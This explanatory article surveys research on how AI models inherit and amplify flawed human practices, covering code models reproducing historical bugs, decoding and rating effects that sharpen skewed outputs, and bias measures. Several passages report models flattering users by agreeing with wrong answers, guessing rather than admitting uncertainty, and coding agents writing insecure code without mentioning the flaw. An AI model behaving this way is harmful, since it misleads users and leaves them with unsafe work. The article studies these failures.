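# How AI systems inherit and amplify flawed human practices, and which audits find the errors

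## What does it mean for an AI system to inherit a flawed practice?

AI systems learn from records of what people have written and decided, and those records include people's mistakes along with their knowledge. A flawed practice is a way of working that is common in a field and produces wrong or unfair results. An inherited error is one an AI system makes by reproducing a flawed practice from its training data or from the documents it works with.

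A bug in one line of Java code is a small example of this. The program had two objects, p1 and p2, and needed an iterator (a helper that steps through an object's parts) for p2. The programmer wrote `p1.getPathIterator(null)`, so the variable iterator2 stepped through the wrong object. The developers later corrected the line. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave the code before that line to GPT-3.5 and asked for the rest. GPT-3.5, now several generations old, is a language model, a system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions or write code. It made the same mistake, writing p1 instead of p2. Across seven models, an average of 44% of the wrong completions were identical to the bug in the original code.

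Software projects keep their history, so a model's training data can include both the faulty line and the corrected one. Guo and colleagues take an exact match with the faulty line as a hint that the model memorised it. That's plausible, but p1 is an easy name to repeat by accident, and a model that wasn't trained on this file might have made the mistake for the same reason the programmer did. Copying a line and forgetting to change one of the names in it is a very common practice, though one person's typo hardly counts as one.

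People can easily draw three larger claims from a case like this, but each needs its own evidence. The first is that AI systems copy flawed practices. To show that, a researcher has to find the practice in both the data and the output, and give some reason to think the system wouldn't have made the error anyway. The second is that AI systems amplify flawed practices, so that they appear more often, or more strongly, in the output than in the data the system learned from. Showing that requires both rates, and the Java study measured only the one for the output. The third is that inherited errors are harder to see than other errors. This is partly a claim about reviewers, so testing it requires counting how many errors of each kind they catch. A system could copy a bad habit without amplifying it, or amplify it so obviously that anyone would notice.

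### Where a flaw can get in

A modern AI system learns from examples that developers supply, rather than from rules they write by hand. A training procedure adjusts the strength of connections inside the system whenever its output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry to write more in the same style. A system learns the working habits reflected in its examples in the same way.

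The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. For every passage x, the model receives a penalty of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability it gave to the passage, and training lowers the average penalty. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true. If programmers finish a certain line wrongly in three files out of four, the model with the lowest penalty gives the wrong ending a probability of three quarters. The text also stops at a cutoff date, so what the model learns can become outdated. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, lists outdated information alongside errors and biases among the things a model takes in during pretraining.

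Systems that sort or score things, such as one that reads X-rays, usually learn from labels, the answers that come with training examples. A label often records a person's decision. A hiring system trained on past applications marked "hired" or "rejected" learns recruiters' decisions, including any unfair ones. Tests have the same weakness, because the reference answers they count as correct also come from people.

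Post-training follows pretraining and shapes a model's behaviour with examples, human ratings or automatic rewards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. Post-training can remove flaws or add them. According to the guide for life scientists, training on human feedback also produces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user.

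AI systems can also inherit a flawed practice from the way they are scored. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. Wrong answers lose no points, so guessing improves the expected score. Nine of the ten widely used tests the paper examined work this way, and developers select models by such scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a factual quiz. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors but often declined to answer, which earned no credit.

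Training produces a model that assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and a procedure called decoding uses them to select one, usually with some randomness. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. A lower temperature makes the most likely words even more likely. If the most likely continuation is flawed, a low temperature can make the model produce it more often than people did.

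Finally, a system can inherit flaws from source documents, the texts it receives while it works, such as a patient's notes or a retrieved report. It can copy a wrong diagnosis from the notes into a summary even if its training data contained no errors.

### Errors with other causes

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes errors that a model inherits from human text from the many that have other causes. It calls the inherited errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the text the model learned from. For example, when GPT-3 was asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the answer from its largest version was seven years of bad luck. The answer from the smallest version was only that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless. GPT-3 also gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). It made that error because it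 hadn't learned multiplication well enough, not because web text had taught it the wrong answer.

A model that fits its training data better should multiply more accurately but also repeat more superstitions. Lin and colleagues tested this prediction with 817 questions in 38 categories, choosing questions they expected some people to get wrong. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each model family, the largest versions were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

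GPT-3's low score is partly by design, because the researchers threw out many questions it reliably answered correctly while they were writing the set. But the GPT-Neo/J family played no part in that filtering and showed the same trend. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those versions. Odd phrasing therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though subtler causes remain possible. These models predate most of today's post-training, so their scores are dated, but the distinction is still useful.

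A model's random errors change from one attempt to the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes named the correct target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. Their detector samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they vary. They note that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data.

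Language models also invent facts for a reason that cleaning their training data would not fix. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the problem is "not purely garbage-in garbage-out". They asked a model for their lead author's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Their mathematical argument assumes error-free training data and treats the model as a yes/no classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so the classifier does badly, and the model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly double the classifier's error rate. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

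Deliberately poisoned data is closer to the subject, since the model learns the error from its data. Someone plants false text hoping a model will absorb it, and the model learns it the same way it would learn an honest mistake. The attacker has a target, and developers who find the planted texts can delete them. A flawed practice is harder to clean up because it has no single author and runs throughout a field's ordinary records, including the work of careful people.

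Asking a model the same question again partly separates inherited errors from slips and inventions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had got wrong, had it answer each one fifteen more times, and picked out the errors that were the same every time. In larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied were much rarer, but consistent errors were as common as in smaller models or slightly more so. This is roughly what we would expect from the mirror example.

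But a steady error is not necessarily inherited, and repetition alone is weak evidence that it was. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data only as a possible cause, and one of their results weighs against it. Of the questions on which one Qwen model was steadily wrong, a large Llama model made the same steady error on only 9.6%. If both models had absorbed these mistakes from the same web text, the overlap should be larger, although some gap is expected because the models differ in size and training.

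### Popular misconceptions and unlisted habits

Kalai and colleagues say that models fresh from pretraining may replicate the factual errors in their training text. They treat this as self-evident rather than proving it, and cite earlier experiments, including TruthfulQA. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues had expected further training to help in 2021, when they recommended training with a different objective over simply building bigger models.

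One likely reason post-training corrects these errors is that the model already represents the right answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares what models answer with what a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can recover from them. Before post-training, two models called nearly every negated statement false, yet the probes could tell the true ones from the false ones about as well as the measure allowed. Post-training corrected the answers and left the probes' performance unchanged. On statements about assorted facts, it changed the answers only slightly, except in OLMo 3, where the answers and the probes' performance both got worse. So post-training helped where the answers fell short of what the model already represented, but did little where the model's knowledge was the limit.

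That experiment concerned negation, so extending its result to misconceptions is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Web text about cracking your knuckles includes the warning about arthritis and also many articles that debunk it. A pretrained model has learned both versions, and post-training only has to favour one of them. People can train for this because they know what to look for. The myth can be corrected in one sentence with a page to cite, and a human rater will probably recognise it. TruthfulQA is a list of such misconceptions.

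Some flawed habits have never been written down as mistakes, such as an outdated rule of thumb that a clinic still follows. The habit appears in record after record, but hardly anyone states it as a claim that could be true or false. If no article debunks it, the model may not have learned a better alternative. A rater who works the same way will approve of it. If practitioners supplied the reference answers, a test may even mark the habit as correct, and training towards a higher score then entrenches it. Lin and colleagues warned that a good result on their questions doesn't imply truthfulness in a specialised field, and most unlisted habits occur in specialised fields.

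The Java line falls between these cases. Its correction was public in the same project's history, so a better version was available to learn. But no one had listed that error as one to train away, and GPT-3.5 still produced p1.

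## Do models repeat known mistakes when the corrections are also in the data?

Most fields don't keep a record of which habits later turned out to be wrong. Software comes close, because a project's history shows which lines its developers later fixed.

Guo and colleagues gave seven models the code that precedes each of 546 real defects in open-source Java projects. They scored only the first line each model wrote, checking whether it was closer to the faulty line or the corrected one. On average, each model produced 151 correct lines, 149 buggy ones, and 246 that resembled neither version. The models did better on ordinary lines. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly for 30% of ordinary lines, but for only 12% of lines with a history of bugs.

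The paper reports that, on average, 44.44% of buggy lines exactly repeated the historical bug. That looks slightly high, since its counts give 415 of 1,043 buggy lines, or about 40%. The share varied widely between models. It was 15% for Gemma-7B and 82.61% for GPT-4o, which wrote the exact bug 152 times and the exact fix 151 times.

Combining the models' answers didn't help much. When the researchers kept whichever completion was most similar to the others, only about 51% of the lines they could classify were correct. Voting removes unusual mistakes but not those that most of the models make.

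### Sorting bugs by what was in the training data

Guo and colleagues couldn't check which version of a line a model had learned from. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) could estimate this because they chose models that learned code largely from the Stack v2, a public collection. They tested StarCoder2 in three sizes, along with Mellum-4B and SmolLM3.

The researchers began with 16,899 pairs of one-statement bugs and their fixes from Java projects. They looked up both versions in the Stack v2, using a compact index that shows whether a snippet is probably there. Neither version was there for 67% of pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%. So a model that only repeated what it had seen should have written more fixes than bugs.

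Next, they gave each model the code before the faulty statement, collected five completions, and counted only those that exactly matched the buggy or fixed version. Many matched neither. Among the matches, bugs were far more common than fixes in all four groups, even where the training data contained only the fix. Bug rates were highest where the data contained only the bug. Where it contained only the fix, the fix rate was modestly higher for StarCoder2 and hardly higher at all for SmolLM3.

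The ratio of bugs to fixes also depends on which bugs the researchers collect. Both studies tested a StarCoder2 model, and on Guo and colleagues' defects it wrote the exact fix 31 times and the exact bug 27 times.

### How a model can score the fix higher and write the bug

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also recorded the probability that a model assigned to every token (a word or a piece of one) in the bug and in the fix. They tried several ways of combining these probabilities into a single score, including the lowest token probability in a line and the geometric mean, a kind of average across the whole line.

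These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2:

| In the training data | Pairs | Fix has the higher lowest token probability | Fix has the higher geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 76% | 57% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 68% | 62% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 73% | 51% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 78% | 44% |

The lowest token probability was higher for the fix than for the bug in every group. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the model in some sense "knows" the fix should be more probable, but still produces the bug when its probabilities are turned into text.

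There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. The chance that a model writes a whole line is the product of its token probabilities:

P(line) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a buggy line has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the fix has 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The fix has the higher minimum token probability, 0.4 compared with 0.2. But only one token in the buggy line is unlikely, so its probabilities multiply to about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the fix. The model will therefore write the bug about three times as often.

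The lowest token probability is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned which line is correct. It favoured the fix most often when the training data contained only the bug, which would be strange if the score reflected learning from fixes. The geometric mean is closer to what determines the output, and it did follow the training data, favouring the bug when the data contained only the bug.

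Even so, the models still wrote more bugs in the pairs where neither version was in the data, although the geometric mean favoured the fix in 57% of them. This may be partly because fixes tend to be longer than bugs. Each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities, while the geometric mean corrects for length. The score also gives every pair equal weight, but only fairly predictable lines are likely to produce an exact match in five attempts, and decoding can favour likely lines further.

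### Copying, or making the same slip

Some of these errors are probably copied from the training data. Guo and colleagues repeated their test on bugs from late 2021 to 2023, which were less likely to be in that data. Only 21% of GPT-4o's buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, compared with 83% in the older set. Gemma-7B's share hardly changed (19% and 15%). GPT-4o had probably memorised much of the older set, although the newer bugs also came from different programs.

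But copying can't explain why bugs also outnumber fixes when neither version was in the training data. Even in the bug-only group, the high bug rate may have another cause, because those bugs lasted through an average of 14,152 saved changes to their projects before being fixed, more than twice the average for all pairs. A bug that lasts that long is probably easy to overlook, and it may be easy to predict for the same reason.

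The prompt also matters, because the code before each bug came from a programmer who was about to make that mistake. If the programmer had misunderstood what a variable was for, the earlier lines may contain the same misunderstanding, and the bug then follows from them more naturally than the fix does.

The way researchers collect these bugs also favours plausible mistakes. Every bug in the set got past the programmer who wrote it, and many presumably got past tests and a reviewer too. Such lines look right to programmers, so a model trained on programmers' code will tend to assign them high probability. The original programmers would score zero on this test, since they got every line wrong the first time, so the test doesn't measure whether models write more bugs than people do in ordinary work.

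The results differed by type of bug, which hints at the cause. When the mistake was a wrong operator, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, the models favoured the fix whichever version was in the data. When the mistake was a wrong number, they usually favoured the version in the training data. By the geometric mean, Mellum-4B favoured the fix in 87 cases to 31 when only the fix was there, and the bug in 102 cases to 56 when only the bug was. This makes sense because the surrounding code often doesn't show whether a limit should be 30 or 60, so the model has to rely mostly on memory.

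Results differed for mistakes in unary operators, such as a missing "not". Mellum-4B favoured the bug in 18 of 23 cases even when only the fix was in its data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the buggy pattern may be much more common in code generally. If so, this is the best example in either study of a model inheriting a habit rather than one person's error.

These models are now small or old, and neither study tested the ones programmers use today. The largest StarCoder2 model has 15 billion parameters, though all three sizes behaved similarly. Guo and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, which produced 192 correct lines and 178 buggy ones.

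### Flawed code nearby

A model can also pick up a mistake from the code it is working on. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, found that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs. Careless code is usually followed by more careless code, so a model trained to predict the next piece of text continues in the same way.

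Faulty code can lead an AI assistant to make mistakes even after a programmer has disabled it. Programmers often disable code by marking it as a comment, which the computer ignores but the assistant still reads. In the experiments in *Comment Traps* (2025), faulty code in comments led GitHub Copilot and Cursor to write more defects, with defect rates as high as 58%. The assistants also completed faulty patterns that the comments had left unfinished, so they weren't simply copying. Telling them to ignore the disabled code reduced the defects by at most 22%.

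*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems called coding agents, which are language models with tools for exploring a project, editing files and running programs. The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where developers had once fixed a memory flaw, removed the code there, and asked an agent to write it again. A typical safeguard against such flaws is a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing past the end of a block of memory. The agent got the same task in two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere mostly had the safeguard and one where it mostly lacked it. The researchers then ran the agent's code on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

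All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was unsafe, with the share of secure results falling by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%, and the smallest drop was 25 points. Because only the surrounding code differed, this is much stronger evidence of causation than the comparisons based on training data. But the test had only 20 tasks, and the researchers chose places with similar code elsewhere in the project, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work.

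The effect was smaller in their other experiment, which had 96 tasks. Three agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to finished applications that they didn't need to use. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure ones lowered the share of working, secure results by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Applications with flaws that couldn't occur in the new one had no consistent effect. So the agents were picking up particular flaws that fitted the task, rather than becoming careless in general, as the 2021 result might suggest.

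Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. Unless asked to review the code, they rarely mentioned the flaw, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the researchers asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar unsafe code in about 76% of cases. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are not very reliable, but these agree with the experiment.

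The agents reproduced flaws that developers had publicly fixed. The corrected code may have been in their training data too, since all the projects are public. Claims of recalling the original code appear in 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning records, though it's unclear which version they refer to.

In the C and C++ tasks, instructions changed the gap between safe and unsafe surrounding code but did not eliminate it. The gap widened to 39–55 points when agents were asked to follow the project's existing style, and was 11–32 points when they were warned about existing bugs or given general reminders about security. In the web application tasks, agents benefited less from secure surrounding code when warned about existing bugs than when told to follow the existing style. The warned agents seem to have relied less on existing code, whether secure or not, rather than learning to pick out the bad examples.

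### How often AI-written code is insecure

The strongest models still write a lot of insecure code when nobody asks for security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) includes results for the leading models of October 2026. On BaxBench, a set of web application tasks, the best commercial models produced code that both worked and passed the security tests 56% to 59% of the time. The failures include programs that didn't work as well as insecure ones. On the SusVibes benchmark, leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower on security tests than on functional tests.

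The evidence is mixed on whether this is improving. Among the 13 models in *Beyond Passing Tests*, those that were better at programming also wrote safer code. But Veracode, a company that sells security testing, found that generated code failed its tests 44% of the time, about the same as when it began measuring. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites that figure and notes that it covers more than a hundred models released over four years. A flat average across so many models can hide progress among the best ones, so it is weak evidence against the newer results.

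None of these figures has a human baseline. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) provide one in *SWE-chat*, using almost 18,000 recorded sessions with coding agents. They used a program to scan the code for known security problems before and after each change. It found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines where an agent wrote more than 99% of the code, 0.15 where people and agents shared the work, and 0.12 where people wrote all of it.

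Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found the opposite in an earlier period, December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan searched proposed code changes on GitHub for risky patterns such as passwords written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its changes were about eight times as long as those of the other groups, which gave them more chances to contain a problem.

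The two studies measured different things, and the differences per line in Kraishan's data were negligible. People also choose which tasks to give an agent. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, developers who let an agent write everything may have been working on riskier code or checking it less carefully. The low rate for shared work fits the idea that checking helps but doesn't prove it.

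A third comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), used separate code samples rather than finished projects. A scanner flagged 3% of the human-written Java samples and a higher share of those from each of the three AI models. Leftover debugging code, a well-known human mistake, appeared 1,948 times in human code and 17,533 times in one model's code.

The difference is striking, but it doesn't show where the model got the habit, because none of these comparisons traced insecure code back to training data. A model may also leave out a safeguard because the request only asked for a working program. In the web application tasks without neighbours, a one-sentence reminder to follow good security practice substantially improved the results of all three agents that Sun and colleagues tested.

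### Finding old flaws in PHP

AI models can also find mistakes that people have left in place. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on almost any PHP server without logging in. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A team at Google's security company Wiz later found both independently, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

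The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote secure code only 42% of the time when similar code nearby was unsafe. The two results are compatible because the PHP researchers used it to look for flaws, while Sun and colleagues asked it to add code to a project. For the PHP audit, Calif used only generally available models and said that knowing PHP's history had been more important than the model.

The history of one of the flaws goes back to a security audit in 2024, Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP's security team couldn't agree on a fix, partly because the options risked breaking other software, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. Work stopped and restarted over many months. The PHP Foundation says the reports in August 2026 made the full impact clear, and the fix became the team's top priority.

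## How can a model's output be more skewed than its training data?

Suppose 60% of the documents in a field follow a flawed practice and 40% follow a sound one. A language model that has learned these documents well will give the flawed practice a probability of 60% when nothing else favors either one. If it picks its answers at random according to those probabilities, about 60% of them will be flawed, the same share as in the documents.

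AI products rarely give answers in the same proportions as their training data. Users want one good answer rather than a fair sample of what people have written, so developers add steps that favour some answers over others. With those steps, an answer found in 60% of the relevant training examples can appear in 100% of the model's responses, or in much less than 60%.

### Favouring the likeliest answer

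The simplest step is to choose the likeliest answer every time. The flawed practice always has the higher probability, so 60% becomes 100%.

Lowering the temperature is a milder version of this. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the flawed practice starts with probability p and there is only one alternative, its new probability is:

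p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 1, the probabilities stay at 0.6 for the flawed practice and 0.4 for the alternative. At T = 0.5, the formula squares both, giving 0.36 and 0.16, so the flawed practice's share rises to 0.36/0.52, or 69%. At T = 0.2, its share is 88%.

Some systems produce several answers and keep the most common one. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of following a flawed practice, at least 13 of 25 answers will follow it about 85% of the time, and the system will keep the flawed answer. With 101 answers, the flawed practice is in the majority about 98% of the time.

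The same steps have the opposite effect on a practice that only 40% of documents follow:

| How the system picks an answer | Flawed practice in 60% of documents | Flawed practice in 40% of documents |
|---|---|---|
| At random, T = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| At random, T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| At random, T = 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Majority vote over 25 answers | 85% | 15% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% |

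All of these steps sharpen the model's probabilities, which removes mistakes found in a minority of documents and entrenches those found in the majority. This is a problem when a field's practices change, because most of its documents may still reflect a habit that most practitioners dropped years ago.

When there are more than two options, a model can amplify a flawed practice that appears in only a minority of its training documents. Suppose 30% of documents take the same bad shortcut, and the other 70% are split evenly among ten sound methods, with 7% each. The shortcut is the most likely single answer, so its share of the output rises from 30% to 65% at T = 0.5, and to 99% at T = 0.2. This could easily happen where careful people each have their own way of doing a job.

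These figures are calculated as if a model chose a practice in a single step. Language models apply the temperature to one token at a time, so the figures would differ for a practice that takes several lines to carry out.

### Models that outperform the people they learned from

Developers sharpen a model's output because this often improves it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The researchers call it transcendence when a model performs better than every person whose data it learned from.

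They also proved that, in their simplified setting, a model can't do this at T = 1. If every expert answers the same kinds of question equally often, a model that has learned perfectly gives a blend of their answers. Its average score is then the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

Transcendence at low temperature requires the most likely answers to score better overall than the best expert's. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, and for a group whose members are each reliable in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. Random errors are spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most people miss it.

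*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this, using 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a large set of invented facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. After training on what these experts wrote, GPT-2, a small, old model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

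A model can't outperform people in this way when they follow a flawed practice, because they all make the same error. This may have happened in the chess results. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, and their moves were less varied than those in the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a stronger player who makes random mistakes. If so, many of the 1500-rated players' mistakes were shared, and sharpening couldn't remove them. The researchers measured the variety of moves only in positions that came up often, so this explanation is still a guess.

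Abreu and colleagues accept that people often share misconceptions, but describe another way a model can do better than its sources. If people write more about what they know well, the correct belief can be common in the data even though most people hold the wrong one. In their simulations, this worked when experts mostly kept to their own subjects. This effect is less likely to help with a flawed practice, because people who follow one usually think of it as normal work and document it like everything else.

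### How ratings tilt the output

Post-training on human ratings changes the probabilities themselves. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score called a reward. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, while penalizing it for moving too far from the model they started with. A setting called beta controls the size of the penalty.

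This procedure has a known ideal solution, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a tilt of the starting model towards high-reward answers. For two competing answers it comes down to one line:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / beta)

A probability of 60% is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose the flawed answer's reward is higher by 0.1 and beta is 0.1. The odds then grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72, to 4.08 to 1. This raises the flawed answer's probability from 60% to about 80%.

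Under the Bradley–Terry model, the most common way to convert comparisons into rewards, a reward difference of 0.1 means that raters chose the flawed answer 52.5% of the time. So raters who are almost evenly split can shift the output by 20 percentage points if beta is small.

Unlike sharpening, this tilt doesn't depend on which practice is more common. The same slight preference would raise a practice from 40% to 64%. If raters had an equally slight preference for the sound practice, the flawed one would fall from 60% to 36%. Ratings can therefore correct a majority's mistake if the raters recognise it.

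Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general rule and tested it on sycophancy. Post-training makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers with that behaviour earn a higher average reward than answers without it, where the average gives extra weight to very high rewards. A few answers with exceptionally high rewards can therefore determine whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. The rule also implies that ratings can't amplify something the starting model never does.

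One experiment used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. This made agreement with the user's mistake more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

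Training on ratings can also make a model's likely answers even more likely, even if no rater has an opinion about the practice. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds a × log(probability) to an answer's reward. The tilt formula then raises the old odds to the power 1 + a/beta. If a equals beta, the odds are squared, as they would be at a temperature of 0.5, and 60% becomes 69%.

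A tuned model can also keep some of the starting model's bias when raters prefer the opposite. If beta is 1, the tuned model matches the raters' preferences only when the starting model was evenly split between the options. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses this problem. Suppose raters choose the sound practice in 60% of comparisons, but the starting model uses the flawed one 60% of the time. The two biases cancel out, so the tuned model uses the flawed practice half the time, although raters chose it in only 40% of comparisons.

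### Does this happen in real models?

Jang, Kim and Lee tested something close to the 60% example in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). They told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and ran this request 200 times at T = 1. It answered A every time, and when they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. But when they asked it to describe the probabilities instead, it stated the 70/30 split accurately.

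Post-training seems to be a large part of the reason. The researchers scored models on a scale where 0 means the answers matched the requested split exactly and 1 means a complete mismatch. OLMo 2, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, scored 0.24 after pretraining. Its score rose to 0.32 after training on examples, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training with automatic rewards. Extra training of another model on computer code, without instructions to follow, did not cause a similar increase.

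The prompt specified the split, so this experiment doesn't show what happens to a split that a model learned from its training data. But Jang and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in a more realistic task. They asked GPT-4o to answer opinion survey questions as various imaginary Americans, repeating each combination of person and question 50 times. In 57% of combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times. Real people with the same age, income and party would disagree more.

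Resetting the temperature won't necessarily undo this skew. In some of the tests, GPT-4o favoured one answer so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but users could set it no higher than 2. A system running at a temperature of 1 can therefore be just as skewed as one that always picks the most likely answer.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that output can also be more varied than the human writing it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset. In the 60% example, such a model might use the flawed practice only 55% of the time but also make rare mistakes more often than people do.

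### Advice to do nothing

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models share this bias by giving 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. In moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than the participants did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, names the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, all of which are now old.

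Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, repeated the result and found another bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so asking whether to stay or whether to leave could produce opposite advice. In dilemmas adapted from the online forum Reddit, changing the wording this way shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. It is debatable whether a preference for inaction is a mistake, but advice that reverses with the wording is hard to defend.

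The final experiment looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots. In an interview with Dolan, Maier attributed them to training models on what companies and users consider good behaviour. The tilt formula shows how this could work, since raters would only need to like cautious answers slightly more. But the comparison covered only one family of models and didn't identify which part of the tuning was responsible.

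These results show that the models were more biased than people, but not that they amplified a bias in their training data, because the study compared them with its participants rather than with that data. The pretrained version is the best available stand-in for the training data, and it lacked the strong biases. So post-training may have created much of the bias rather than amplifying what the model had already learned.

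### Measuring amplification

Researchers first developed measures of amplification for systems that label images. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a set of photographs in which cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, and found that the disparity rose to 68% in a trained model's output. If these figures are differences between the two groups' shares, women were the cooks in about 67% of the training images and 84% of the model's labels.

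The basic measure subtracts one disparity from the other:

amplification = disparity in the output − disparity in the data

For cooking, the disparity in the model's output is about 35 percentage points larger than the disparity in its training data. A difference of zero means that the model matches its data, and a negative difference means that it has reduced the disparity.

Optimising a model for accuracy can make its output more skewed than its training data. Suppose 67% of the cooks in the data are women, and some photographs don't show clearly whether the cook is a man or a woman. A model that labels all of these unclear cooks as women will be right 67% of the time, while one that labels a random 67% of them as women will be right only 56% of the time. Training and testing for accuracy therefore favour the more skewed model, but only for unclear pictures, because a model that labelled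 every image correctly couldn't amplify the skew.

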